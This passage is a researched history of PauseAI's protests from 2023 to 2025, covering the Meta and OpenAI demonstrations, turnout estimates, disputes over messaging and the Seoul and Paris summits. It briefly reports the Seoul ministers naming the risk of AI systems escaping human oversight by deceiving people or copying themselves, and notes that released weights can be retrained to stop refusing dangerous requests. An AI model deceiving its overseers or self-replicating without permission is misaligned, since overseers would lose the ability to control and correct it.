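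The summit also produced two more practical results, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Participants agreed that governments would test AI models and that developers would submit their models for testing. Britain set up a permanent AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, Perrigo (2023) reported that Sunak promised governments early access to the companies' systems but gave few details.

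The summit's agreements did not include a pause, and The Oxford Scientist found a moratorium "conspicuously missing" from the discussions. PauseAI had asked for controls before training, whereas the testing agreement applied to models that companies had already built. Speaking to The Inside View a few months later, Elmore objected to that general approach because it "requires building stuff that you don't know is safe first". A government that believes it can catch dangerous abilities in time will see testing as a sensible first step. PauseAI does not believe this, so it would think even a well-run testing program left the main danger in place.

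The governments at the summit agreed on a statement about AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration, which was the closest they came to giving PauseAI what it wanted. The United States and China both signed it, which was useful to the campaign because the treaty PauseAI wants would need both countries. But the Declaration was not legally binding and did not require any company to stop or delay anything.

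In PauseAI's press release for 1 November, Meindertsma said he was glad that Britain was "spearheading AI safety" but did not see "the level of urgency that it deserves". He had said exactly the same in the release for 21 October, before the summit had produced a declaration, so he was criticising the British government's plans for the summit. PauseAI's introduction to the Bletchley protest was warmer. It congratulated Britain on acknowledging nearly every risk from AI and investing £100 million in safety, but added that "good is not good enough".

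## Two San Francisco protests, at Meta and at OpenAI

Holly Elmore led protests in San Francisco at Meta on 29 September 2023 and at OpenAI on 12 February 2024. Both had a narrower target than a pause. At Meta she objected to how the company released its models, and at OpenAI to its work for the American military. Both got press coverage, while the larger international protest held between them got little. Both San Francisco protests also drew complaints from people who shared her worries about AI but thought her message was inaccurate.

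### Meta, 29 September 2023

A trained language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called its weights. OpenAI and Google keep their models' weights on their own computers and let customers use the models over the internet. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within weeks someone leaked them online. Meta then released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, to the public.

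Elmore called this "irreversible proliferation". A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter what goes in and out, correct a fault, or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies people download, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. In her press release, published as insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), Elmore added that Meta had released a base version of Llama 2 with no safety training. She warned that such models could help people run phishing campaigns or plan biological attacks, and she wanted AI regulated like medicines or aircraft, which have to be safe before they are sold.

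*Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023) called on Meta to stop publishing model weights, take the risks of AI seriously, and take responsibility for harm done by its models. It did not mention a pause, which may be why PauseAI lists the protest as unofficial. The narrower complaint attracted some people who rejected PauseAI's main demand. Matthew Barnett was "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now" but planned to attend because he thought published weights would eventually help terrorists.

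Readers corrected the call twice before the protest. One, replying to the LessWrong copy, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, pointed out that a base model has no safety measures to remove. Elmore answered that she had not known Meta had released a base model. The call had also accused Meta of exploiting the goodwill of the open-source community when its models were not truly open source. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this amounted to accusing Meta of not being open enough, the opposite of Elmore's main complaint. She removed the accusation and called it "maybe too subtle for a protest".

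Ngo also disliked the call's opening claim that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". He thought the models Meta had released so far would do more good than harm, but that continuing the policy with stronger ones would be dangerous. If campaigners called current models unsafe and little happened, he argued, politicians would have reason to disbelieve them in five or ten years. Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and would become more so. Another commenter, Tyler Johnston, thought the distinction hardly mattered at a protest, because most of the public would conclude only that Meta's work on AI was bad.

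Johnston may be right about passers-by, but Ngo was worried about officials and journalists, who keep records of what campaigners say. Elmore could easily have met his objection by calling the policy dangerous, as she did when speaking to the press. DailyAI quoted her as saying that it would become more dangerous as models grew more powerful.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the protesters. DailyAI mentions only "a group" and a banner reading "Don't open source doomsday". Before the protest, Elmore said that even 12 people or fewer would be a success if the protest got media attention and the organizers learned from it. She said PauseAI's earlier protests had each drawn fewer than ten. The protest began at 4 p.m. on a Friday so that campaigners could talk to employees as they left work, but no account of such a conversation has been found.

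### The case for open release

Coverage of the Meta protest also included arguments against it. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, noted that some people consider openness the only way to make AI trustworthy. DailyAI ended its article by doubting that a select few should control AI.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, whose signatories included the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, made the same case for openness. It called openness "an antidote, not a poison" and argued that it helps new developers build AI responsibly. Outside researchers can also examine a model much more thoroughly when they have its weights.

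Some of the objections on LessWrong were specific to Meta. Its models were weaker than the best closed ones, so publishing them gave safety researchers better models to experiment on without giving anyone the most dangerous systems. Free models might also take income from OpenAI and Google, the companies closest to building what the protesters feared. Elmore called these "all good points" but said the main problem was Meta's plan to keep publishing weights as its models became more powerful.

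Both sides could therefore agree that a release is irreversible and still disagree about whether Meta should have released this model, because being unable to recall a model matters little if it is fairly harmless. Elmore's case depended on Meta continuing to release its models once they became dangerous, and Meta had given no sign that it would stop.

Later events supported her point about the loss of control. Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, used Llama 2 to build a model for military use, according to GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*. Meta had rules on how people could use its models but no way to take back the weights it had released. The episode does not show that the military model was dangerous or that the researchers needed Llama 2 to build it.

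Meta does not seem to have answered the protesters directly. Two months later, its executives said at an event that sharing its AI technology had brought no major drawbacks, Bloomberg reported in *Meta Says There’s Been No Downside to Sharing Its AI Technology* (2023). The company also had commercial reasons to continue. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* attributes the policy to Meta's frustration at being left behind by ChatGPT, and notes that openness helped it recruit from universities. In July 2024, TIME reported, Meta released the weights of what it called the first frontier-level open model.

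Meta eventually withheld a model's weights when it launched Muse Spark as a closed product in April 2026, a decision Bender (2026) complained about in *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto*. The launch came two and a half years after the protest, and nothing connects the two. By August Meta was promoting open models again, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Elmore had contrasted Meta with the other leading laboratories, but OpenAI has since joined Meta and more than a hundred other companies in signing a letter in favor of open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

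### What a protest costs

Elmore said the Meta protest and the San Francisco protest of 21 October each cost about $2,000, not counting her salary, and she considered them successful at that price. A critic who had attended the October protest replied that the participants bore most of the cost. The critic said many of them could earn $100 an hour or more, which brought the real cost to over $10,000.

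The critic did not show the calculation, but the October turnout of 30 to 40 people over two hours makes it easy to reconstruct. These totals include Elmore's $2,000 and assume that everyone's time had the same value:

| Value of participants' time | 30 people | 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Two hours each at $100 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Three hours each at $100, including an hour's travel | $11,000 | $14,000 |
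| Three hours each at $50, including an hour's travel | $6,500 | $8,000 |

The critic's figure is therefore plausible only with some travel or preparation time added and at the full hourly rate. Others in the discussion questioned that rate. Most employees earn nothing extra by working on a Saturday, so few protesters gave up $100 an hour in pay. One participant suggested valuing weekend work at half the normal rate, as in the table's last row, and said the day had been so good that they would have paid to attend. The critic had found protesting more tiring than ordinary work.

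The weekend discount applies less to the Meta protest, which took place on a Friday afternoon, when attending probably meant leaving work early. But nobody can work out the total without a count of the protesters.

Elmore replied that she had only called the protests "financially cheap", and that she was probably the only person the October protest had seriously kept from other work. But her estimate leaves out her own time. If she had spent two 40-hour weeks on a protest, that time would have been worth $8,000 at $100 an hour, as much as two hours from each of 40 protesters.

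A donor deciding whether to pay for placards and permits needs Elmore's figure, while a safety researcher deciding whether to spend an afternoon at a protest needs something closer to the critic's. Elmore's cash costs come to between 67 cents and a dollar for each of the 2,000 to 3,000 people thought to have noticed the October protest. Adding three hours of each participant's time at $100 an hour raises that to roughly $4 to $7. Neither figure counts people who saw pictures later.

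### OpenAI, 12 February 2024

While preparing for the Meta protest, Elmore found its message harder to explain than she had expected. She wrote on LessWrong that she would probably keep her next several events focused on a pause, "a message much better suited to advocacy". The OpenAI protest began with that focus. Elmore wrote in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that she planned it about six weeks ahead as a general protest against the company.

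On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. A week later TIME reported that the company was taking on the Pentagon as a client. Elmore based the protest's "small ask" on this news, since a specific, topical demand would interest reporters. The "big ask" was still a pause.

In its announcement, PauseAI (2024) told OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon and accept no military clients. It also argued that OpenAI did not understand how its own models improved, citing Sam Altman's remark that predicting their abilities was a "fun guessing game" for employees. The announcement listed a British protest on the same day, with the location undecided. Of the two, only the San Francisco protest appears in PauseAI's list of past protests, so the British one may not have taken place.

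VentureBeat reported that "dozens" of protesters gathered outside OpenAI on Monday evening as employees were leaving, more than the dozen or so KQED reported outside the company in May. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* also says "dozens", but it cites VentureBeat for other details and probably took the figure from there too.

The protesters urged OpenAI's engineers to stop working on advanced AI. Elmore told VentureBeat that companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. She said Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but when the board tried in November, it could not enforce its decision. She saw the usage policy as another safeguard that disappeared when it became inconvenient. Neither article includes a reply from OpenAI.

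Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had also criticized the policy change. In the institute's *OpenAI quietly deletes ban on using ChatGPT for military and warfare*, she called the timing notable because armed forces were using AI to choose targets in Gaza. She also said the remaining wording was vague and left it unclear how OpenAI would enforce it.

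### Was the announcement misleading?

One of the protesters, Mikhail Samin, thought the announcement had given people a false idea of what OpenAI was doing. He sent Elmore a draft of his criticism that same night and later published it on the Effective Altruism Forum as *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (Samin, 2024). He pointed out that the only Pentagon work then known was a project on open-source cybersecurity tools. The announcement did not mention this, or that OpenAI was also in talks about preventing suicide among veterans, or that its policy still prohibited using its products to develop weapons or harm people.

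Samin also argued that the old policy had never stopped OpenAI from working with the military, because it set terms for users of the public service and the company could always sign a separate contract with the Pentagon. A commenter who helps run LessWrong agreed, arguing that terms of service are mostly promises by users to a company, so OpenAI had not broken a promise by changing them.

Samin gave some evidence that people had been misled. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they believed OpenAI was helping the Pentagon with military uses of AI, which might help Israel. The day after the protest, he told three participants what the work involved, and they were surprised. His housemate decided not to attend after learning the details. This evidence involves few people and comes only from Samin, but the press coverage supports his concern. VentureBeat quoted the announcement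 and reported that OpenAI had taken on the Pentagon as a client without mentioning cybersecurity, though The Decoder did mention it.

Elmore's first defense concerned a different mistake. Her original text said that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that sets out the company's mission, when it had changed only its usage policy. She was horrified when she noticed, because the accusation was much more serious than the facts supported. She spent hours correcting every copy she could find, added a note admitting the error, and told the protesters in their group chat. Samin accepted that she had made an honest mistake and corrected it, but he objected to what the corrected version still left out.

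Elmore said she had not expected readers to assume that the work involved weapons, and thought she was too familiar with the subject to see how a newcomer would read the text. She also opposed even harmless military work because it was "a foot in the door" for more. She added that an announcement has limited space, but conceded that she should have removed the language implying hypocrisy once she knew that only the usage policy had changed.

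Another commenter, Jason, found the announcement "significantly misleading" because it described the deleted ban on "military and warfare" immediately before the Pentagon contract, so an ordinary reader would connect the two. He declined to call it deceptive, since that would require knowing Elmore's intentions. He suggested that she show future drafts to people from different parts of the intended audience.

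Samin showed that the announcement was misleading, which Elmore largely accepted, but he did not show that she meant to mislead anyone. He had warned her on 31 January that people without the background might think OpenAI was helping with offensive operations. This gave her a chance to fix the problem and weakens her explanation that nobody had pointed it out. But she says his criticism confused her and she thought he was arguing that cybersecurity work was harmless. They also disagree about whether she had told him before the protest that she wanted no more advice. Samin offered to show their private messages to a third party, but no independent reading of them has been published.

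Elmore showed that she corrected the charter mistake promptly and that a person could oppose the Pentagon work knowing what it was. Later events made her prediction look better. In 2026 OpenAI reached an agreement that allowed the Defense Department to deploy its technology across the military. Landymore's *Top OpenAI Executive Quits in Protest* reports that OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the agreement. Protesters were outside OpenAI's headquarters again that year, chanting against a "robot war", according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. But the 2024 announcement did not include the argument that harmless work would lead to something worse. One more sentence could have told readers that the current work was on cybersecurity and that Elmore feared what would follow.

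The LessWrong commenter also objected that people who came to a PauseAI protest to support a pause were being counted as opponents of military contracts, a separate issue on which they might disagree. Better wording would not have resolved this objection. The commenter had attended an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one. The Pentagon demand gave reporters a reason to come but put off some of the network's natural supporters.

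Samin wanted the effective altruism community to create ways to check public statements before they went out. Elmore refused on behalf of PauseAI US, saying it was not an effective altruist organization and did not need that community's approval. She decided instead that her first employee would review all communications, which only volunteers had proofread until then.

### No AGI and Stop AI

PauseAI organized the OpenAI protest with No AGI, a small group led by Sam Kirchner. Both groups wanted OpenAI to stop trying to build AGI, but for different reasons. PauseAI would accept AGI if someone could show that it was safe. No AGI opposed building it at all, because it believed that even a safe system that did everyone's work would deprive people of a source of meaning. Kirchner called this "the Psychological Threat", and PauseAI included it in the joint announcement. Kirchner told VentureBeat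 that researchers should look instead at whole brain emulation, the reproduction of a human brain in a computer.

Later in 2024, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI. The group wants the American government to shut down OpenAI and permanently ban AGI, according to a statement quoted in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. It uses civil disobedience, and police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI's code of conduct prohibits such methods. Elmore told Goldman that she had disagreed with Kirchner and Reichstadter over breaking the law and had "kicked them out".

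In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to go to its offices and "murder people". Days earlier he had allegedly assaulted another leader of Stop AI during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him, and members contacted OpenAI and the police because they feared what he might do. No attack took place. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in July 2026.

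PauseAI then added a notice to its page about the 2024 protest. In it, PauseAI condemns the threats and says that Kirchner attended only as a representative of No AGI, that he was never "a member, volunteer, or leader within PauseAI", and that it has no affiliation with him or Stop AI. PauseAI had good reason to say this, because it depends on politicians and the public believing that it is peaceful, and the page still named Kirchner as a contact for one of its protests.

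PauseAI has good grounds to deny any current connection, but its account of the past is harder to accept. Goldman reports that both founders of Stop AI had been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore could hardly have kicked out people who had never taken part. The two accounts may reflect different ideas of membership, since in early 2024 the network was a loose collection of volunteers and Elmore ran its American branch largely on her own. Even so, the notice says only that Kirchner "participated", while the announcement above it calls him a "protest co-organizer". A more accurate notice would have said that PauseAI worked with him once, at a lawful protest, and parted from his group when he and Reichstadter wanted to break the law.

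## The protests of 13 May 2024 before the Seoul summit

On Monday 13 May 2024, eight days before the second AI summit opened in Seoul, PauseAI held protests in as many as thirteen countries, more than on any earlier day. TIME and WIRED covered them. Journalists counted the crowd in only two cities, London and San Francisco, and found about 32 people in total.

### Thirteen countries and fourteen cities

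Gordon's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024), published in TIME, reported protests in thirteen countries and named six. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) put the number of cities at fourteen and named four. WIRED also mentioned Rome and Ottawa. KQED reported about a dozen protesters outside OpenAI in San Francisco, while Phan's *OpenAI launches new AI model GPT-4o, a conversational digital personal assistant* (2024), for the local television station ABC7, reported "dozens".

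| Country | City | Who names it | Known turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | London | Gordon, DailyAI, WIRED | about 20 |
| United States | San Francisco | KQED, Phan | about 12, or "dozens" |
| United States | New York | DailyAI | no count |
| Germany | Berlin | PauseAI, before the day; Gordon names only the country | no count |
| Australia | Sydney | DailyAI | no count |
| Brazil | São Paulo | DailyAI | no count |
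| Italy | Rome | WIRED | no count |
| Canada | Ottawa | WIRED | no count |
| Norway | unknown | Gordon | no count |

The totals of fourteen cities and thirteen countries are compatible, since the United States had protests in two cities and each of the other countries would have had them in one. These reports leave five of the thirteen countries unidentified.

Both totals probably came from PauseAI. Gordon was in London, where she took the photograph that illustrates her article, and she could hardly have checked twelve other countries before publishing that night. PauseAI's history now gives the same total, with the same six examples in the same order, so PauseAI may have copied the sentence from TIME. If so, the agreement between the two does not confirm the number.

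The plan had grown quickly. An early version of PauseAI's event page, which mistakenly called 13 May a Saturday, listed only San Francisco and Berlin. In an appeal to supporters before the protest, PauseAI promised eight cities.

Any attendance figure for the day is a guess. If all fourteen protests took place and each of the twelve uncounted ones drew between five people, as in Brussels the year before, and twelve, as in San Francisco, the total would be between 92 and 176. Phan's "dozens" would add at least another dozen. An estimate of 100 to 200 people worldwide is reasonable, but it depends mostly on the assumption about the twelve uncounted protests. Those may well have been smaller than the ones in London and San Francisco, which were among the network's most experienced groups.

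### Outside the technology ministry in London

The London protesters gathered outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was in charge of British AI policy. The location suited PauseAI's demand that ministers open talks on a treaty, because Michelle Donelan, the minister who ran the department, was about to co-chair the ministers' session in Seoul. It did not suit the network's other demand, that ministers attend the summit, because Britain, as co-host, was obviously going to attend.

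Gordon and WIRED both put the crowd at about 20. The protesters chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" and offered leaflets to civil servants. Anthony Bailey held a sign comparing the human race to Russian roulette. He told Gordon that he could see the benefits of new AI systems, but that the systems people could most easily lose control of also had the most potential for profit. Companies would naturally build those systems, he said, unless someone persuaded the companies of the danger.

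Other protesters had more immediate complaints. Gideon Futerman, the Oxford student who had protested at Sam Altman's talk in London the year before, said in a speech that the way AI companies treated their workers and took other people's work to train their models showed they could not be trusted. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, said demand for freelance work had fallen dramatically since ChatGPT came out. She was more afraid of what later systems might do, and had come mainly because she thought experts' warnings were not reaching the public.

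These complaints affect how large the protests could become. One campaigner had argued online beforehand that most people care much more about losing their jobs than about human extinction, so a movement limited to people worried about extinction would stay small. Others would join only if the protest kept to catastrophic risks and left out jobs and copyright. The London speakers covered catastrophic risks as well as jobs and copyright, which suggests PauseAI was already moving toward the broader movement.

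### OpenAI launches GPT-4o

In San Francisco, about a dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters on Monday morning while the company launched GPT-4o in an online broadcast. GPT-4o was a faster model that could hold a spoken conversation and respond to camera input. Axios' *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities* (2024) describes demonstrations in which it coached an employee through deep breathing and read a story aloud in a robotic voice.

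The protest coincided with OpenAI's launch by chance, since PauseAI had chosen the date because of the summit. The timing probably helped the protest get into the local news. KQED's headline contrasted OpenAI's "big update" with the protesters' call for a pause, and the launch gave ABC7 a reason to send someone to the building. The San Francisco protest in October 2023 was larger, but nothing was happening at an AI company that day and it received hardly any coverage.

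The launch also took up much of the space in Phan's story about GPT-4o. She gave the protesters one sentence and one quotation before returning to the product's features. The only outside expert she interviewed, Ahmed Banafa of San José State University, was enthusiastic and described the model as acting like a friend and an assistant. A reader could easily have concluded that the protesters objected to a talking chatbot.

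GPT-4o was an awkward example for PauseAI, which wanted to stop companies from training models more powerful than GPT-4. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, described the new model as faster than GPT-4 but with the same level of intelligence. If so, a pause might not have prevented it. But Murati also told Axios that a more substantial successor to GPT-4 would follow later in the year, and PauseAI did want to prevent that kind of model. None of the reports on the protest mentioned her remark to Axios.

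PauseAI's spokesperson, Liron Shapira, told Phan that the group was "not anti-technology" and loved that GPT could be useful. But he told KQED that the AI companies were only a few steps away from systems more intelligent than humanity, which nobody would know how to control. The signs outside were aimed at OpenAI's employees, and one told them to quit their jobs and trust their consciences. OpenAI did not answer KQED's request for comment.

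### How small protests became world news

PauseAI's protests drew coverage more because they took place in thirteen countries than because of how many people attended. TIME's headline referred to "protesters around the world", and Gordon introduced PauseAI as a "small but growing" movement. She reported that only about 20 people protested in London. A magazine with an international readership would have had little reason to cover a protest of that size outside a British ministry if it had not been part of an international event. DailyAI also led with the global protests and did not report turnout.

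Protesting in many cities at once suited PauseAI's scattered volunteers. The group could not bring 150 people to one street, but it could ask a few people in each of a dozen cities to protest on the same morning. Each extra city made the protests a bigger story, even if only five people came. The drawback is that a list of countries shows how widely a cause has spread but not how many people support it in each place.

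The reporters mostly treated the protesters' fears with respect. Gordon spent about as much of her article on expert opinion as on the protest. She cited a report commissioned by the American government that compared the arrival of advanced AI to that of nuclear weapons, and noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent AI researchers, believed AI might cause human extinction. For the opposing view, she quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist: "people are exploiting the fear about the technology". LeCun had said this to WIRED five months earlier, so he was not responding to the protest. The article contains no reply from the ministry.

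DailyAI was more doubtful. It pointed out that earlier protests against nuclear weapons and genetically modified food had led to action, but that world leaders accepted those dangers more widely, while PauseAI had to compete with excitement about benefits people could already see. It quoted PauseAI's website and a post on X but did not interview any protesters.

Journalists also simplified the demand. Gordon wrote that PauseAI would let companies continue if they first agreed to thorough safety evaluations. PauseAI's condition was stricter, because companies would have to show that their models were safe, not just agree to have them tested. KQED described the limit as systems more powerful than ChatGPT, which is an OpenAI product, not a particular model, but it made clear that PauseAI did not object to more routine AI products.

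### Sit-ins or legal protest

WIRED reported a disagreement inside the network. Some members had discussed sit-ins, while PauseAI's leaders wanted to stay legal and moderate.

PauseAI's account of the danger gives its members a reason to consider sit-ins. If superhuman AI is only a few steps away, as Shapira told KQED, a campaign that brings a dozen people to OpenAI's door has very little time to grow. A sit-in would also make a small group more effective, because the company would have to respond to a dozen people blocking its doorway, even without the press attention that a protest on the pavement needs.

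The leaders took this position because they were trying to persuade governments. Only governments can sign the treaty PauseAI wants, and a minister takes less political risk by meeting campaigners who obey the law. A sit-in at a company's office would have given ministers no reason to attend the Seoul summit. Volunteers would also have faced different policing and penalties in each country, with very little money to support them. The leaders could not have approved sit-ins without changing the network's code of conduct.

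PauseAI believes that only violence makes a protest backfire. This belief does not explain why protests should stay legal, because a sit-in can be illegal but is normally peaceful. The case for legality has to rest on trust and the safety of volunteers.

People who worried about AI also disagreed about whether to campaign at all. One critic argued online that a movement's methods determine who joins it, that loud protests attract people who are good at being loud, and that the founders may later be unable to change the movement's course. The critic thought that environmentalists had harmed their own cause by opposing nuclear power, and that experts working quietly in governments and research institutes achieved more on complicated technical questions.

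A campaigner replied that letting AI companies carry on was the greater risk, and said that the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement were better comparisons. These examples help to justify protest in general. But people in all three movements deliberately broke the law, so the examples support the PauseAI members who wanted sit-ins at least as well as they support the leaders who did not.

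There is no sign that anyone held a sit-in on 13 May. The reports from London and San Francisco mention only standing protests. DailyAI described no sit-ins either, though it asked whether "sit-ins, placards, and handing out leaflets" would be enough to move world leaders, who did not change their policy.

### The demands and the Seoul agreements

Besides attendance and treaty talks, PauseAI wanted the summit's main goal to be an international AI safety agency, DailyAI reported. The early event page repeated the appeals of October 2023 almost word for word. In a statement quoted by KQED, Joep Meindertsma said the 22 people in the room in Seoul were "the only ones who have the power to stop this race".

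The summit produced one set of agreements among governments and another with companies. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the texts of the government agreements, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the companies' promises.

| PauseAI's demand | Result in Seoul |
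|---|---|
| Ministers attend | Ministers from 27 countries, and the European Union, signed a statement |
| Talks on a treaty to pause AI | None; governments planned to propose risk thresholds before the next summit |
| An international safety agency | Ten countries and the European Union agreed to work toward a network of national institutes |
| Rules that apply before training | Sixteen companies promised to assess risks, "as appropriate, before and during training" |
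| Safety ahead of economic growth | Governments called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" |

Governments only partly met the protesters' request for attendance, which was the easiest one to meet. KQED reported before the summit that Brazil would not attend, and Brazil is not among the signatories, although São Paulo was one of the cities with a protest. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. For PauseAI that was a step backward, since China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

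The ministers came closer to PauseAI's view when they described the dangers. They wrote that an AI system could pose severe risks if it helped people make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Loss of control is PauseAI's central fear, so it was significant that 27 countries put this in writing. But the ministers promised only to help identify the level at which such risks become severe, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready for the summit in France.

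The companies came closest to agreeing to a pause. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen firms, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Read on its own, this second commitment sounds like what the protesters had been chanting for.

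The pause PauseAI demanded would put the burden of proof on the company, but under the Seoul commitments a company may go ahead unless it finds the risk intolerable by a standard it has written itself, with input from governments "as appropriate". The commitments are voluntary, set no penalty for breaking them, and allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Each company must also say how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in its assessments, so it could comply by saying that they do not.

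Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 open letter for a pause, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, he added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". PauseAI was less impressed, noting the companies' signatures and the ministers' statement as the summit's results but remarking that companies had ignored earlier voluntary commitments.

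Others were also divided over the summit. The Washington Times (2024) reported critics who thought the promises fell far short of what was needed, and Semafor took the smaller attendance as a sign of declining interest in safety. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, described a lower turnout as normal for an event billed as a "mini summit". It called the growth of government safety institutes the real achievement, since Japan, South Korea and Canada were setting up their own alongside the British and American ones. These institutes can test models and share methods, but unlike the agency PauseAI proposed, they would not have to approve a training run before it could begin.

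Nothing in the agreements suggests that the protests changed them. None of the documents mentions a pause, and governments and sixteen companies on several continents could hardly have negotiated the texts in the eight days after 13 May. The companies' promises turned out to be more useful to PauseAI than the ministers' statement, because they named the firms and required each to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. More organizations had signed by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Later that year, PauseAI held a protest accusing Google of breaking its promises.

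## The February 2025 protests around the Paris summit

Between the Seoul and Paris summits, PauseAI held a small protest in London over a more technical meeting, the gathering of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Ten countries and the European Union had agreed in Seoul to work toward a network of these institutes. On 21 November, PauseAI invited people to King Charles Street, next to the Foreign Office, to ask the British government to "Come back from San Francisco with a treaty". The event page lists ten people as having gone, but there is no known count of those present.

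The organizers described the San Francisco meeting as the next AI safety summit, which overstated its importance, since the institutes' staff could not have negotiated a treaty to halt training. The Paris summit was a better target because heads of government would be there.

### Eighteen announced cities

PauseAI scheduled its protests around the Paris summit from Friday 7 to Tuesday 11 February 2025. Its announcement, *Next International Protest*, listed 18 cities in 16 countries, four more cities than DailyAI had reported in May 2024. A journalist confirmed only one of the 18 protests, in London.

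| City | Evidence beyond the announcement | Known numbers |
|---|---|---|
| London | News report with a photograph | about 20 present |
| Melbourne | Newspaper preview and event page | 13 registered |
| Brazzaville, Republic of the Congo | Event page | 16 or 17 registered |
| New York | Event pages for three days | none |
| Berlin | Event page | none |
| Stockholm | Event page | none |
| Victoria, Canada | Event page | none |
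| Copenhagen | Organizer's invitation | none |
| Paris | Plan for a conference | none |
| Brussels, Prague, Oslo, Kristiansand, Trondheim, Kinshasa, N'Djaména | None known | none |
| Zürich, Milan | None known; PauseAI had not yet given details | none |

According to Valentine Jones, around 20 people met in Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February. About as many had protested outside the technology ministry in May. Joseph Miller, one of the two hosts, told Jones that governments were "racing ahead with no consent from society". He wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, since it had the largest safety institute in the world.

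The Melbourne protest was scheduled for 2 p.m. on Saturday on the lawn outside the State Library. The day before, *'Most Dangerous Technology Ever'* (Swan, 2025) reported that a dozen supporters had registered and that the organizers hoped for more. PauseAI Australia's *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia* now shows 13 registrations, so the article, which ran in two of the country's best-known newspapers, seems to have brought in hardly any. Some people may have come without registering.

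The figure for Brazzaville is even less reliable. One copy of the event's page on the registration site Luma, *Manifestation Sur L'intelligence Artificielle À Brazzaville*, shows 17 people as having gone, and a later copy shows 16. The number changed after the event, so it cannot be a record of who was there.

PauseAI's New York group took registrations for protests outside the Puck Building in Manhattan on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* does not explain the location, but OpenAI had leased space there for its first office in the city, according to Commercial Observer's *AI Firm OpenAI Inks Deal for 90K-SF Office at Kushner’s Puck Building* (2024). Luma's *AI-Safety Protest Berlin* lists the Berlin protest at the address of the federal ministry then responsible for digital affairs.

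The Copenhagen organizer promised printed signs and a dinner paid for by the Danish branch. He called the event the city's second PauseAI protest, which suggests that at least one of those announced there earlier had taken place. In Victoria, the organizers planned an information session with pizza and a group photograph, followed by a silent candlelit vigil. They wrote in Luma's *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)* that the vigil was "not specific to AI" and welcomed people who feared war, climate change, capitalism, communism or asteroids. A count of AI protesters in Victoria would therefore have to exclude at least some of the people at the vigil.

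PauseAI's French branch, Pause IA, hoped to hold a larger event in Paris. In its *Presentation Document*, Pause IA proposed a day-long conference on 8 or 9 February, with more than 200 participants and at least ten partner organizations. It had not yet found an auditorium when it wrote the plan, and there is no known report of either the conference or the Paris protest.

### Kenya and the two Congos

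PauseAI, in its history of the network, describes the February 2025 global protest as larger than the one in May 2024 and credits it with adding Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo. More cities were announced than in May 2024, but it is unknown whether more people came, because only London has a head count.

PauseAI did not announce a protest in any Kenyan city. The best lead is a later funding appeal, Manifund's *Pause AI Kenya Hub*, in which the Kenyan group's director, Seth Momanyi, says the group began its activities in February 2025 but does not mention a protest. The new group may have held one too late for the list, or PauseAI may have counted the group's founding as part of the international event.

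The list at least included Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo. But the only known event page from either Congo is for Brazzaville, capital of the neighboring Republic of the Congo, which PauseAI's history does not mention. PauseAI may have confused the two countries, whose capitals face each other across the Congo River. Until a photograph or local report turns up, neither addition should count as a confirmed protest.

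### A summit with little time for safety

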